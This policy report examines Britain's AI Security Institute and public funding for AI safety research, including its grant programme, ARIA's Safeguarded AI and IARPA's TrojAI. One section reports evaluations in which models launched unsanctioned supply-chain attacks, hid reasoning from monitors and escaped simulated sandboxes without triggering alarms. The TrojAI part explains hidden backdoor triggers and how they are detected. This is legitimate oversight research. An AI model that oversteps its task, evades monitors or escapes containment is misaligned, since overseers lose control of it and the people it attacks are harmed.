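The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and rebuilt its defences with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume. By then AISI had restricted internet access, begun monitoring evaluations live and changed how it designs them. Britain therefore went about two months without some of its most important tests while companies kept releasing models. Another country could avoid this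 by paying for live monitoring before it runs its first dangerous test.

### What to publish

AISI promised at its founding to make its work available to the world, but some findings would help attackers, and others belong to companies that shared them in confidence. It gives away much of its testing software, including a tool called Inspect, so that other laboratories can run similar evaluations. It also published a technical account of its July incident within about eight days. Publishing the account was embarrassing for a body that advises others on safety, but it warned other testers who might have made the same mistakes.

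AISI is less open about some models. A study in December 2026 included results for a system that AISI identified only by the code name DERWENT, without revealing who had made it. AISI may have had to agree to this secrecy in order to test the system. Readers can learn something from the results about where the technology is going, but a customer or a foreign regulator cannot use them to judge a particular product. Much of AISI's advice to ministers is also private, so its influence may be larger or smaller than the public record suggests.

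### How the work changes with the risk

Irving started AISI's work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The institute soon split the safety case team into several. In *Reflections on AISI*, he explains that risks range from those already present to those yet to appear, and that each needs a different kind of work.

Misuse of AI to make biological weapons is one of the more familiar risks. Developers broadly agree on what an attacker would try and have installed safeguards against it, so AISI's researchers can attack those safeguards and tell each developer where they failed. The results are easy to interpret because each attack either works or doesn't.

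Loss of control is harder to study, since experts disagree about whether it could happen and how. AISI's researchers simulated defences against it before any developer had real ones to attack. This could reveal weak ideas with little effort, but the results were only as realistic as the simulated defences.

Researchers still dispute what the alignment problem would look like in systems much more capable than today's, so much of the work is basic research that may lead nowhere. Irving does not think any single approach is very likely to succeed, and favours a portfolio of them.

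A manager who judged all three groups by the same standard would make bad decisions. The team attacking safeguards can report new flaws every month, so it would look far more productive than the alignment team even if alignment mattered more. As the institute grew, Irving went from spending about 80% of his time on safety cases to spending about 80% advising most of the research teams and the rest on alignment.

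### Three studies from 2026

After the July incident, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to know whether newer models would behave the same way. To avoid putting anyone at risk, it used language models to simulate the entire setting, including the people and websites an agent might attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new model, when asked only to complete a cyber evaluation, made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. It did so in 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). The comparison between models is more informative than this rate, which should be much lower for ordinary users, because AISI had switched off the model's cyber filters and built the scenarios to resemble the ones that had gone wrong.

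In a second study, the AI Security Institute (AISI) examined how long a safeguard on a commercial model can protect the public before similar abilities become freely available. It compared the cyber abilities of closed models, which only the developer can run, with those of open models, which anyone can download. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If AISI finds a dangerous cyber ability in a new closed model, the government may have only about half a year to prepare for attackers who can use that ability without safeguards.

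The third and most ambitious study examined whether people can still tell what AI agents are doing. In May 2026 AISI published a report on how oversight might weaken, based partly on 25 expert interviews. AISI then measured some of the warning signs in its tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

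A monitor is often another AI model, which reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. Reading the reasoning helps only if the agent has to write down its plans. Taylor and colleagues tested this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without showing their working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested before it had solved problems that would take the student more than about six minutes.

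The researchers also told models to leave certain subjects out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. This shows that models can omit subjects on request, but it does not show that they do so in normal use.

In another experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of such runs, and DERWENT did so in 32%.

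The 45% sounds worse than it is, because it excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to take part. Unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The version AISI tested was also unreleased and had its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. But refusals offer little protection if someone steals a model and trains it not to refuse. The trend between generations is also hard to dismiss, since AISI saw no sign that it would reverse by itself.

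Models also often suspect they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96% of runs. Even an institute with excellent access could therefore end up measuring how models act under observation. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

### Institutes elsewhere

Other governments have copied parts of the British model. Most of the funding figures below come from a 2024 comparison by Araujo and colleagues, so they are older than the figures for AISI.

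| Body | Where it sits | Funding | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | Cabinet Office | £66m in 2025/26 | Evaluations and research |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Under the government's science and technology council | Unclear | Evaluations and guidance on standards |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre | $37m at the centre's launch in 2022 | Research |
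| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute | No comparable figure | Evaluations and research |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Federal industry ministry | C$50m over five years | Research, much of it by outside scientists |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | €46.5m to set up | Enforcing the EU's AI law, and evaluations |

Singapore and South Korea used existing research centres, which spared them much of the work of setting up a new organisation. However, an existing centre may take on a new title and continue its work unchanged. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether Singapore's centre had become an institute like Britain's. Canada relies more on scientists outside government, so it has less need to compete for staff, but its ministers may have fewer experts at hand when they need an answer quickly.

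These countries belong to an international network of institutes, so they don't each need to repeat AISI's work. Irving advises newer institutes to do enough research of their own to understand the subject, but not to test for every risk as AISI tries to. They can then combine their results with those from other institutes and nonprofits. He has also found that governments sometimes listen to evidence from another government that they would ignore if it came from a nonprofit, so even a small institute can be useful as a trusted messenger.

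Unlike Britain's AISI, the EU's AI Office has legal powers. It regulates the whole European market, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a company that refuses. AISI has many more specialists to examine models, while the AI Office has needed charities to pay for some of the tests it wants to use. A country that wanted both expertise and legal powers could keep its researchers in an institute like AISI and let a separate regulator order access on their behalf. Companies might then share less voluntarily, but the institute would no longer lose access to a model whenever a company changed its mind.

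## Running a grant programme for outside researchers

A government institute can hire only a limited number of people, and many of those who could help with alignment are mathematicians, economists or physicists who don't want to leave their universities. Governments usually reach them by offering grants. Britain's main programme of this kind is the Alignment Project, which AISI launched on 30 July 2025.

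### Pooling the money

The project started with over £15 million. DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) lists partners including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business and charitable funders such as Schmidt Sciences. Amazon also offered up to £5 million in computing credits. This was a lot of money for the field at the time. Transformer, a news site that Open Philanthropy pays for, reported in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

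By February 2026 the programme's total funding had reached £27 million. Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute had joined, and OpenAI had given £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money. OpenAI explained in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it had no influence over the selection and was paying for more of the proposals that reviewers had already vetted. At the average grant size, its money would cover about 12 projects. OpenAI could support outside research without building its own review system, although money from AI companies can create conflicts of interest even when the donor has no say in the selection.

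Pooling also helped researchers, because one application could reach many funders. But each funder could score proposals by its own criteria and set its own terms. The Canadian contribution of up to C$1 million, through the research organisation CIFAR, was only for Canadian research. Companies could receive investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant.

AISI also left restrictions on publication to be settled case by case, depending on who was paying. This is a weakness in a public programme because the economic argument for public money depends on everyone being able to use the results. A government could avoid the problem by requiring partners to accept a common publication rule before they join.

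### From application to award

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published a list of research priorities and invited people who had never worked on alignment to apply. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited the first application to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. After checking each applicant's eligibility and finances, AISI's researchers applied five tests, all of which a proposal had to pass: whether it was relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it.

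Researchers at AISI then spent three or four weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its methods, plan and budget. These "Research Sponsors" could not sit on the final panel, in case they favoured proposals they had helped to write. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals, and a board made the final decisions.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is about 7.5% of all applications and 59% of those shortlisted. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was £450,000.

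The short form saved researchers a lot of work. If it took two days to complete and a full proposal took another 18, the two-stage process would have taken applicants about 3,400 working days, compared with 16,000 if all 800 had written full proposals, a saving of roughly 57 years of one person's work.

However, about 700 teams were rejected on the basis of 1,200 words, while the independent panel turned down only 41. AISI's timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist. Together the applications could have contained nearly a million words, so even if many arrived early, most can have had only a quick reading. Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback, as AISI had warned in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), so newcomers to alignment, whom the programme particularly wanted to attract, would have learned little from a rejection.

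AISI planned to tell applicants the outcome between 5 and 19 November 2025, 14 to 16 weeks after the launch. It announced the awards on 20 February 2026, just over 29 weeks after the launch, though successful teams may have heard earlier. Coefficient Giving approved its far larger grant to Resolution in six weeks, but it was considering one team rather than comparing hundreds of unfamiliar applicants.

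The payment rules in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* protected taxpayers but put some strain on small organisations' cash flow. AISI paid monthly in arrears, after researchers had reported on their milestones, and would consider a single advance payment only in exceptional circumstances. On a one-year grant of £450,000, a team would have to find about £37,500 for salaries and other costs before the first payment arrived. A university can easily do this, but a new nonprofit with two employees may not be able to.

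Hiring was another difficulty. AISI wanted work to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement. It expected most projects to last between six months and two years, but recommended only four to six months for projects it funded directly. When applicants objected that they could not recruit a postdoctoral researcher in two weeks, AISI let them build the delay into their plans. But the grant ended if its holder moved to another university. These rules favour professors who already have a team over newcomers who need to assemble one.

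### Some of the funded projects

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is taking a safety-by-design approach to building a system called Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The researchers train the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue goals of its own.

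Bengio is also one of the advisers who, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI), guide the programme's direction and research focus. Under its procedure, AISI took account of conflicts of interest from the first stage, but it did not explain in its announcement of the award how it had handled this one. It could easily have added a sentence saying who had taken part in the decision.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. They are studying memory, among other subjects. A designer can make an AI system forget something, which is impossible with a human employee, and this may offer new ways to influence how the system behaves. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports that Ben Van Roy of Stanford is working on a general mathematical model of how training could produce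 a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk.

Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta studies failures too rare for ordinary testing to detect. If a model fails once in a million attempts, a tester who runs 10,000 trials has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, but the same model would fail every day if it had millions of users. Jiang plans to adapt statistical methods that other fields use for rare events.

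All four projects drew on knowledge from outside mainstream AI safety, which is some evidence that the open call reached new people. It is too early to judge the results.

### The missing second round

When AISI announced the awards, it promised to open a second round that summer, and in March 2026 it still expected to do so. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely". AISI gave no reason, but said it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

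Staffing is a more plausible explanation for the absence of a new round than a lack of demand, since AISI had turned away more than 700 applicants. The selection process depended heavily on AISI's own researchers, and the team that ran it had lost several members to Resolution, departures that Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates to June. In July the government also abolished DSIT, whose online portal had received the applications. Either event could have delayed a new round, but there is no public evidence that either did. AISI has not abandoned the subject, and in October it was advertising for someone to lead part of its alignment work.

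There are only partial substitutes so far. Resolution, a new organisation, said in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it would pass on a small part of its money to outside researchers and to shared resources for the field. Schmidt Sciences, one of the original partners, ran a separate competition with a deadline in May 2026. It offered $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. The competition closed before AISI changed its plans, so it was not a response to the change.

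Cancelling the follow-up round wasted some of the effort that went into the first. AISI had spent weeks helping each of the 41 teams that failed at the last stage, and had told applicants they could revise their proposals and try again. Funded teams whose projects last the default one year will also have no new round to apply to when they finish in early 2027.

A country that copied the programme could make its version less dependent on a few experts. A research council could permanently handle the applications, contracts and payments, while specialists from the institute and universities took turns as reviewers. If several specialists left, the next round might be smaller or later, but the programme would be less likely to stop altogether.

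### Other public programmes

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) took a more traditional approach in its 2023 programme with Open Philanthropy. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) required applicants to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages, with no short first stage. NSF would return the proposal without review if any of four required sections was missing. Employees of Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators, a rule that is easier to enforce than a promise to manage conflicts of interest as they arise.

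In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. Most of the projects were on robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous machines, and only Harvard's was explicitly about systems like ChatGPT. Such work can prevent serious accidents, but little of it addresses how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe.

The wording of the call probably explains much of this. NSF asked for research on any system that learns, gave healthcare and finance as examples, and excluded research on defending systems against attackers, so experts in robot safety could apply without changing their research topic. AISI defined the problem more narrowly but accepted applicants from almost any discipline, which suits a funder that wants new people to work on a particular risk.

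NSF's grants could last three or four years, whereas AISI's default was one. An average Alignment Project grant is worth about $600,000, so a one-year grant provides roughly twice as much money per year as the average NSF grant. NSF projects were slower to start. CPS-VO, an online network for researchers in the field, lists a second-round project that began in October 2024, more than eight months after the application deadline.

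AISI had already tried smaller grants. Its £5 million Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and considered applications as they arrived. Applicants could expect a decision in roughly eight to ten weeks, including two weeks of work with an AISI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. Another scheme, Systemic Safety Grants, supported 20 projects on how AI could disrupt services such as healthcare and energy. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) puts the total funding at about £4 million.

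Canada used the Alignment Project to find projects for its own programme. A smaller country can save a lot of work by sharing another country's application process in this way. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that CIFAR funded four Canadian teams, which brought its AI safety programme to 16 projects. Each team gets C$165,000 for a year and may get a second year. Extending all four at the same rate would bring the total cost to C$1.32 million, more than the C$1 million Canada had pledged.

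| Programme | Total | Size of each grant | How researchers applied | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27m | £50,000 to £1m | 1,200 words, then a full proposal | Researchers worldwide |
| NSF programme | $20m | Up to $1.5m | One proposal of up to 15 pages | US universities and nonprofits |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £5m | £50,000 to £200,000 | Short form at any time, then a full proposal | Universities and nonprofits worldwide |
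| Canada's share of the Alignment Project | Up to C$1m | C$165,000 a year | Through the Alignment Project | Canadian researchers |

### Choosing the rules

With £27 million, a government could make 135 grants of £200,000 or 27 grants of £1 million. If each small project independently has a 1% chance of a breakthrough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 74%. Each large project would need about a 5% chance to match that. Large grants are therefore better only when five times as much money makes success more than five times as likely. This can happen if a project needs a whole team or expensive computing and would achieve almost nothing without them.

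Small grants also take more staff time. AISI's reporting rules typically include a monthly call, which would mean 1,620 calls a year for 135 projects but 324 for 27. A sensible compromise is to begin with small grants and reserve part of the budget for large ones to the teams that do well, so that the funder learns something about a team before risking £1 million on it.

An open call finds people the funder doesn't know, but it can attract more applications than reviewers have time to read. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that the organisers of a British cybersecurity competition used AI to reject half the applications before any person saw them. Short application forms could make the overload worse, since a language model can write a plausible 1,200 words in moments. Reviewers who can no longer learn much from the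 writing may rely on applicants' reputations, which would defeat the purpose of an open call. A 15-minute interview with each promising newcomer would be harder to fake than a written application.

Choosing a team directly is much faster than running an open competition and spares hundreds of others from writing proposals that fail. It works well when only two or three groups in the world could do the job. But officials will tend to choose people they already know, and it is hard to show taxpayers that no better team existed. A government that chooses this way should have an outside expert look for alternatives before it decides, and should publish its reasons.

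Peer review and expert discretion can each exclude good ideas. Review panels tend to be cautious, and because AISI requires every proposal to pass five tests, an unusual project can easily get rejected over one doubt. A theory of how future AI systems might behave could be original and important yet fail the test of practical use. A few in-house experts can take such risks if they make the decisions, but their own preferences will shape the whole programme. AISI gave its experts most of the power at the first stage, when they had the least information. It could have let each of them send one or two proposals to the final panel over colleagues' objections, like the "golden tickets" that the Institute for Progress recommends for American science.

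A single funding round is easy to launch and to cancel. It suits a question with a clear end, such as whether a particular safeguard works, but it gives universities little reason to create posts and students little reason to change subject. NSF announced two deadlines from the start, so a team that failed in May 2023 knew it could try again in January 2024. Steady funding, however, can keep paying for old priorities. A second-round project that began in October 2024 will run until September 2027 under rules that NSF wrote in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT.

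A government could commit to running an annual competition for five years and rewrite its research priorities each year. If it cannot promise even a second round, it should tell applicants so at the launch and set aside some of the first round's money to extend the best projects. It could also keep a ranked list of the proposals that narrowly missed, so that a partner that joins late, as OpenAI did, can fund them without asking anyone to apply again. The list would also help later researchers compare funded and unfunded applicants.

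## Directed programmes, computing power and duties on companies

An open grant call depends on researchers to propose the right projects. When officials already know what they want built, they can set the goal themselves and pay several teams to reach it. They can also lend researchers computing power, pay only for results, or make AI companies bear the cost.

### Safeguarded AI

In a directed programme, a manager with technical expertise sets a goal, divides the work among teams, and stops paying for whatever is failing. The best-known example is the US military's DARPA. Britain adopted the approach in 2023 when it set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Parliament exempted ARIA from freedom of information law and the usual procurement rules, which lets it move quickly but makes its choices harder for outsiders to check.

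ARIA gave its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million. David Dalrymple, who designed the programme, wanted AI systems that come with a mathematical proof of safety as well as test results. For example, an AI system might be used to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and set a requirement, such as keeping the chance of a blackout in any year below one in 10,000. The AI system then proposes a plan for running the grid and a proof that this plan meets the requirement. A much simpler program, called a gatekeeper, checks the proof, which is far easier than finding one. If the proof fails, an ordinary controller runs the grid instead, so nobody has to trust the AI system or understand how it works.

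ARIA planned three strands of work. Some teams would build the mathematical language and software for writing such models and checking proofs. A new organisation with £18 million in funding would train AI systems to use those tools. Other teams would try the method on practical problems, such as those in electricity grids and mobile phone networks.

ARIA later dropped the new organisation and concentrated on the tools, because companies' general-purpose models had improved so quickly that it expected those models to use the tools without special training. The organisation would have taken about 31% of the budget. A manager who can cancel that much of a plan has an advantage over a committee that has to wait for its three-year grants to end. But the plan needed changing partly because it relied on one forecast of how AI would develop.

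A more basic difficulty is that a proof covers only what the engineers put into their model. If they left out the possibility that an attacker bribes a technician, the proof gives no protection against it. Defining harm is also much harder for an assistant that talks to millions of people than for a grid. Supporters of the approach reply that systems with proven limits could do much of the valuable work, which would reduce the pressure to rely on general-purpose agents that nobody can verify. Even if they are right, companies would still have to choose the safer systems.

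### TrojAI and the American defence programmes

IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2019 to deal with hidden triggers in AI models. Someone who tampers with a model's training can make it behave normally until a particular signal appears in its input. For example, a vision system might recognise every stop sign correctly except those with a certain yellow sticker, which it reads as speed limit signs. Ordinary testing will almost never reveal this, because the tester doesn't know about the sticker.

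The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, ran the tests. It trained large collections of models and planted triggers in about half of them. Teams received some of the models, labelled to show which contained triggers, so that they could develop detectors. They then submitted their detectors to NIST, which ran them on models the teams had never seen. Each detector had to give the probability that a model contained a trigger. The early rounds used small image classifiers, and later ones covered language, object detection and other tasks.

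The scoring penalised confident mistakes, and lower scores were better. A detector that always answered 50% would score 0.69, and the target was half that. A detector could reach this by giving the right answer a probability of about 71% every time. If it gave the right answer for one model a probability of only 1%, it would score 4.6 on that model, enough to outweigh many good answers.

Two methods proved useful. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces that tampering leaves in a model's internal numbers. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that reliably makes the model err. Researchers also found "natural" Trojans, patterns that make a model err even though nobody planted them. These cause false alarms, and an attacker who discovers one can use it without altering the training data.

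The programme made good progress on small models but did not solve the problem for large language models. Weight analysis works best when researchers can compare many clean and tampered models of the same design, and nobody can afford to train hundreds of frontier models for this purpose. The problem is relevant to loss of control as well as sabotage, because a model that misbehaves only when it receives a signal resembles one that misbehaves only when it detects no monitoring. TrojAI's most reusable product may be its testing method, in which an independent agency withholds the answers from the competing teams.

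In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness, with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The plan set no budget or deadline. Two related DARPA programmes began before the plan, so they are not evidence that it had any effect. AIQ looks for mathematical ways to predict what an AI system can do, and SABER attacks military AI systems to find their weaknesses. The Genesis Mission followed a year later, but it is mainly about using AI for science.

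### A new public laboratory

In October 2026, Britain chose to set up an independent nonprofit laboratory for research on biological threats. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the laboratory will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It will start with early detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments.

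A nonprofit can accept donations more easily than a ministry, and the government hopes philanthropists will contribute. However, a nonprofit lacks a ministry's direct access to official information, so the laboratory will work with the public health and animal health agencies and the defence science laboratory. It will also work with the medicines regulator on preparing for emergencies and on rules for AI-designed medicines.

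The companies are providing their £200 million in kind, as Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic's contribution of up to £100 million includes model credits, access and technical support. Model credits give free use of a company's AI models, so they cannot cover staff salaries or laboratory equipment.

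The face value of credits can also mislead. If it costs a company 50p to provide £1 of model use, £200 million of credits costs the companies £100 million. If the laboratory would otherwise have bought only £30 million of model use, the credits save it £30 million, and it may find less valuable uses for the rest. Access to models that the public cannot use could be worth more than the credits, but it has no market price. A treasury should record the companies' cost, the laboratory's saving and the access to models separately instead of adding them to the public money.

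The laboratory will depend heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic. This is less worrying than it would be for an institute that evaluates their models, because detecting an outbreak or designing a vaccine doesn't usually require assessing either company. The laboratory will also work with Google DeepMind, which may provide its own models, and with Basecamp Research, a British company that develops AI for biology. The laboratory's researchers will be in a stronger position when the credits run out if they can move their work from one company's model to another's.

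Britain had earlier put public money into a laboratory before securing any from industry. Sims, in *Government signposts all-new Laboratory for AI Security Research*, reported an initial £8.22 million of government funding and an invitation to companies to add more. That approach lets officials settle the research agenda before sponsors join, but companies may never contribute. With the AI Biosecurity Lab, ministers could announce a much larger total on the first day, but they had not yet named the scientific advisory committee that will help guide how the laboratory uses the money.

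### Computing power as a grant

A university team may have good ideas and enough staff but lack the computing power to run a large experiment. Governments can help by building a shared computer and giving researchers time on it. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,400 advanced chips, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, and NVIDIA's *The AI Makers* names UK Research and Innovation as its funder. In January 2024, the United States opened a pilot National AI Research Resource, which combined time on federal machines with donations from companies.

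In October 2026 NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, pledged $250 million of computing over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026), citing the company's statement, reports that most of the $50 million a year will go to the wider research community and the rest to Imperial College London and two university-led laboratories, BOLD at Oxford and SOFAIR at University College London.

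If an hour on one advanced chip costs $2.50, then $50 million buys 20 million hours, enough to keep about 2,280 chips running all year. That is roughly two-fifths of the number in Isambard-AI, which scientists in many other fields also want to use. The actual number of hours will depend on the price NVIDIA uses to value its gift. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that British cloud companies will supply the computing, but that their names and the terms had not been settled.

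The terms will also determine how much of the work is about safety. SOFAIR's leader, David Barber, told UKRI that the laboratory would create a new generation of open-source models and reduce dependence on a few providers. Such models could make safety research easier, since outsiders can examine them freely, but building them is not in itself safety research. NVIDIA says the donated computing is for safety and security, so somebody should check how the laboratories use it. EconoTimes notes that NVIDIA also plans to invest in five British start-ups, including one working on quantum error correction and another modelling brain diseases, and officials should not count those investments as money for AI safety.

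NVIDIA has less reason than a model developer to care what researchers find out about any one model. But it wants more people to use its chips, and a team that builds its software around them may become a customer when the donated computing runs out. Governments can get more from donated computing by also funding engineers. Without engineers, a small research group can waste a large allocation on failed runs, or never use it.

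### Matched funding

A government that doesn't know which projects are best can let informed contributors reveal what they value, and add public money to their choices. The simplest version adds £1 for every £1 that a project raises, which favours whichever project has the richest backer. The economists and computer scientists Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a different rule in 2019, known as quadratic funding. It rewards projects that many contributors support:

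total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)²

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the individual contributions. If four companies give £1 million each, each square root is 1,000. The roots add up to 4,000, and squaring that gives 16 million, so the project receives £16 million. A single gift of £4 million has a square root of 2,000. Squaring that gives 4 million, so the project receives no public money.

| Contributions | Private money | Project receives | Public top-up |
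|---|---|---|---|
| One gift of £4m | £4m | £4m | Nothing |
| Gifts of £3m and £1m | £4m | £7.5m | £3.5m |
| Two gifts of £2m | £4m | £8m | £4m |
| Four gifts of £1m | £4m | £16m | £12m |

The rule is designed to remove the temptation to wait for others to pay. In the last row, an extra pound from any one company adds about £4 to the project. A company will therefore keep giving until another pound in the project is worth only 25p to it. At that point, another pound is worth 4 × 25p = £1 to the four companies together, which is what it costs. The project therefore reaches the best size for the group even though each company considers only its own interests.

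The same result holds for unequal gifts. If a project's total is F, an extra pound from a company that has given c adds £√F/√c to the total. The company stops giving when another pound in the project is worth £√c/√F to the company. Adding these values across all the contributors gives (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)/√F. By the formula, the numerator equals √F, so the sum is always £1.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes using this rule for safety research. AI developers would decide which projects to support, and the government would top up their contributions. Developers know a lot about which research would help them, so the government would need to do little vetting.

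But the rule counts only the benefits to contributors. In the earlier example, five AI companies together bore 5% of the loss from a catastrophe, so their contributions would not reflect the other 95%. Trout tries to solve this by first making developers pay for the risks they create, which gives them a financial reason to care about the whole loss. On its own, quadratic funding would mostly subsidise research that several companies already want.

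Collusion can defeat the rule even when every contributor is genuine. Suppose four companies each want £1 million for a project that is useless to the other three. If each pays for its own project, there is no top-up. If they agree to split their money equally across all four, each project receives four gifts of £250,000, which the rule tops up to £4 million. The companies still spend £4 million in total, but taxpayers add £12 million without any sign that the projects benefit anyone else.

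A donor could more simply commit fraud. Under quadratic funding, dividing £4 million among 100 fake contributors would turn it into £400 million. Gitcoin, a platform that has funded open-source software this way since 2019, has had to work hard to detect fake accounts. Checking identities would be easy if only a few large developers could take part, but a small group can also collude more easily. A government could limit the damage by capping the top-up for each project and investigating companies that repeatedly support one another.

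### Prizes and promises to buy

Unlike a grant, which pays for effort, a prize pays for success. It works well when the organiser can state the goal exactly and check who has reached it. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, asked teams to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA planted flaws in widely used software, so it knew what the systems ought to find. In the final, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted.

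DARPA's challenge dealt with two common weaknesses of prizes. A team with a one-in-ten chance of winning £10 million should spend no more than £1 million on the attempt, and it needs that money before it wins anything. DARPA gave $1 million each to seven small companies so that they could compete. It also required the finalists to release their systems publicly, so defenders could use the work of teams that lost.

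Alignment is much harder to turn into a contest, because there is no agreed test for whether a very capable system does what people intend. A prize for passing a deception test might go to a team that trained its model to pass the test, even if the model still deceived people elsewhere. In 2022 the nonprofit Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas about how to get a model to report the information it holds. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 for promising ideas, though none solved the problem. A public agency could run a similar contest to find new people at low cost, as long as it did not claim that the winners had solved alignment.

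In an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy a product if someone develops it to a set standard. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received a subsidy on each dose if their vaccine met the specification. The science was already well advanced, and the promise mainly gave companies a reason to build enough factories.

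A government could use the same method for biological defence. For instance, it might promise to buy 1,000 air sensors at £20,000 each, provided they detect a reference pathogen at a set concentration and rarely give false alarms. It would pay £20 million if someone succeeded and nothing otherwise. In 2025, Britain announced a commitment of up to £100 million for AI hardware from British start-ups, although its purpose was to support the industry. A similar promise could cover chips that help inspectors verify how a data centre is being used. The method would not suit interpretability, because a government could hardly write the specification until the research had been done.

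### Making companies spend more

AI companies have far more money and better access to frontier models than any public programme, so a government might get more research by requiring them to do it. Writing in *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

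The proposal would also change public budgets. A third of UK Research and Innovation's £1.6 billion for AI over four years is about £133 million a year, more than twice AISI's planned budget before the October 2026 increase. A company with an annual AI research budget of £9 billion would have to devote £3 billion of it, more than all the private giving expected for the field in 2026.

A fixed share is hard to enforce. If work such as training on human feedback counts, a company might comply by relabelling its existing teams. If it doesn't count, the law would exclude some research that reduces risk. A company could also shrink the requirement by reclassifying research as product development. Regulators would need a narrow list of eligible subjects and the power to inspect accounts, and even then the companies would choose the projects.

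A levy avoids the last problem because the company hands over the money and someone else spends it. Britain introduced one for gambling in April 2025, after years of voluntary contributions from gambling companies to research and treatment. Operators now pay a percentage of their gambling income, and a fifth of the proceeds goes to research through UK Research and Innovation. A similar levy on AI developers would give independent researchers a steady income that no single company could withdraw. It would not give them access to the companies' models, so a government might need to require both the levy and access.

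### Research paid for through insurance

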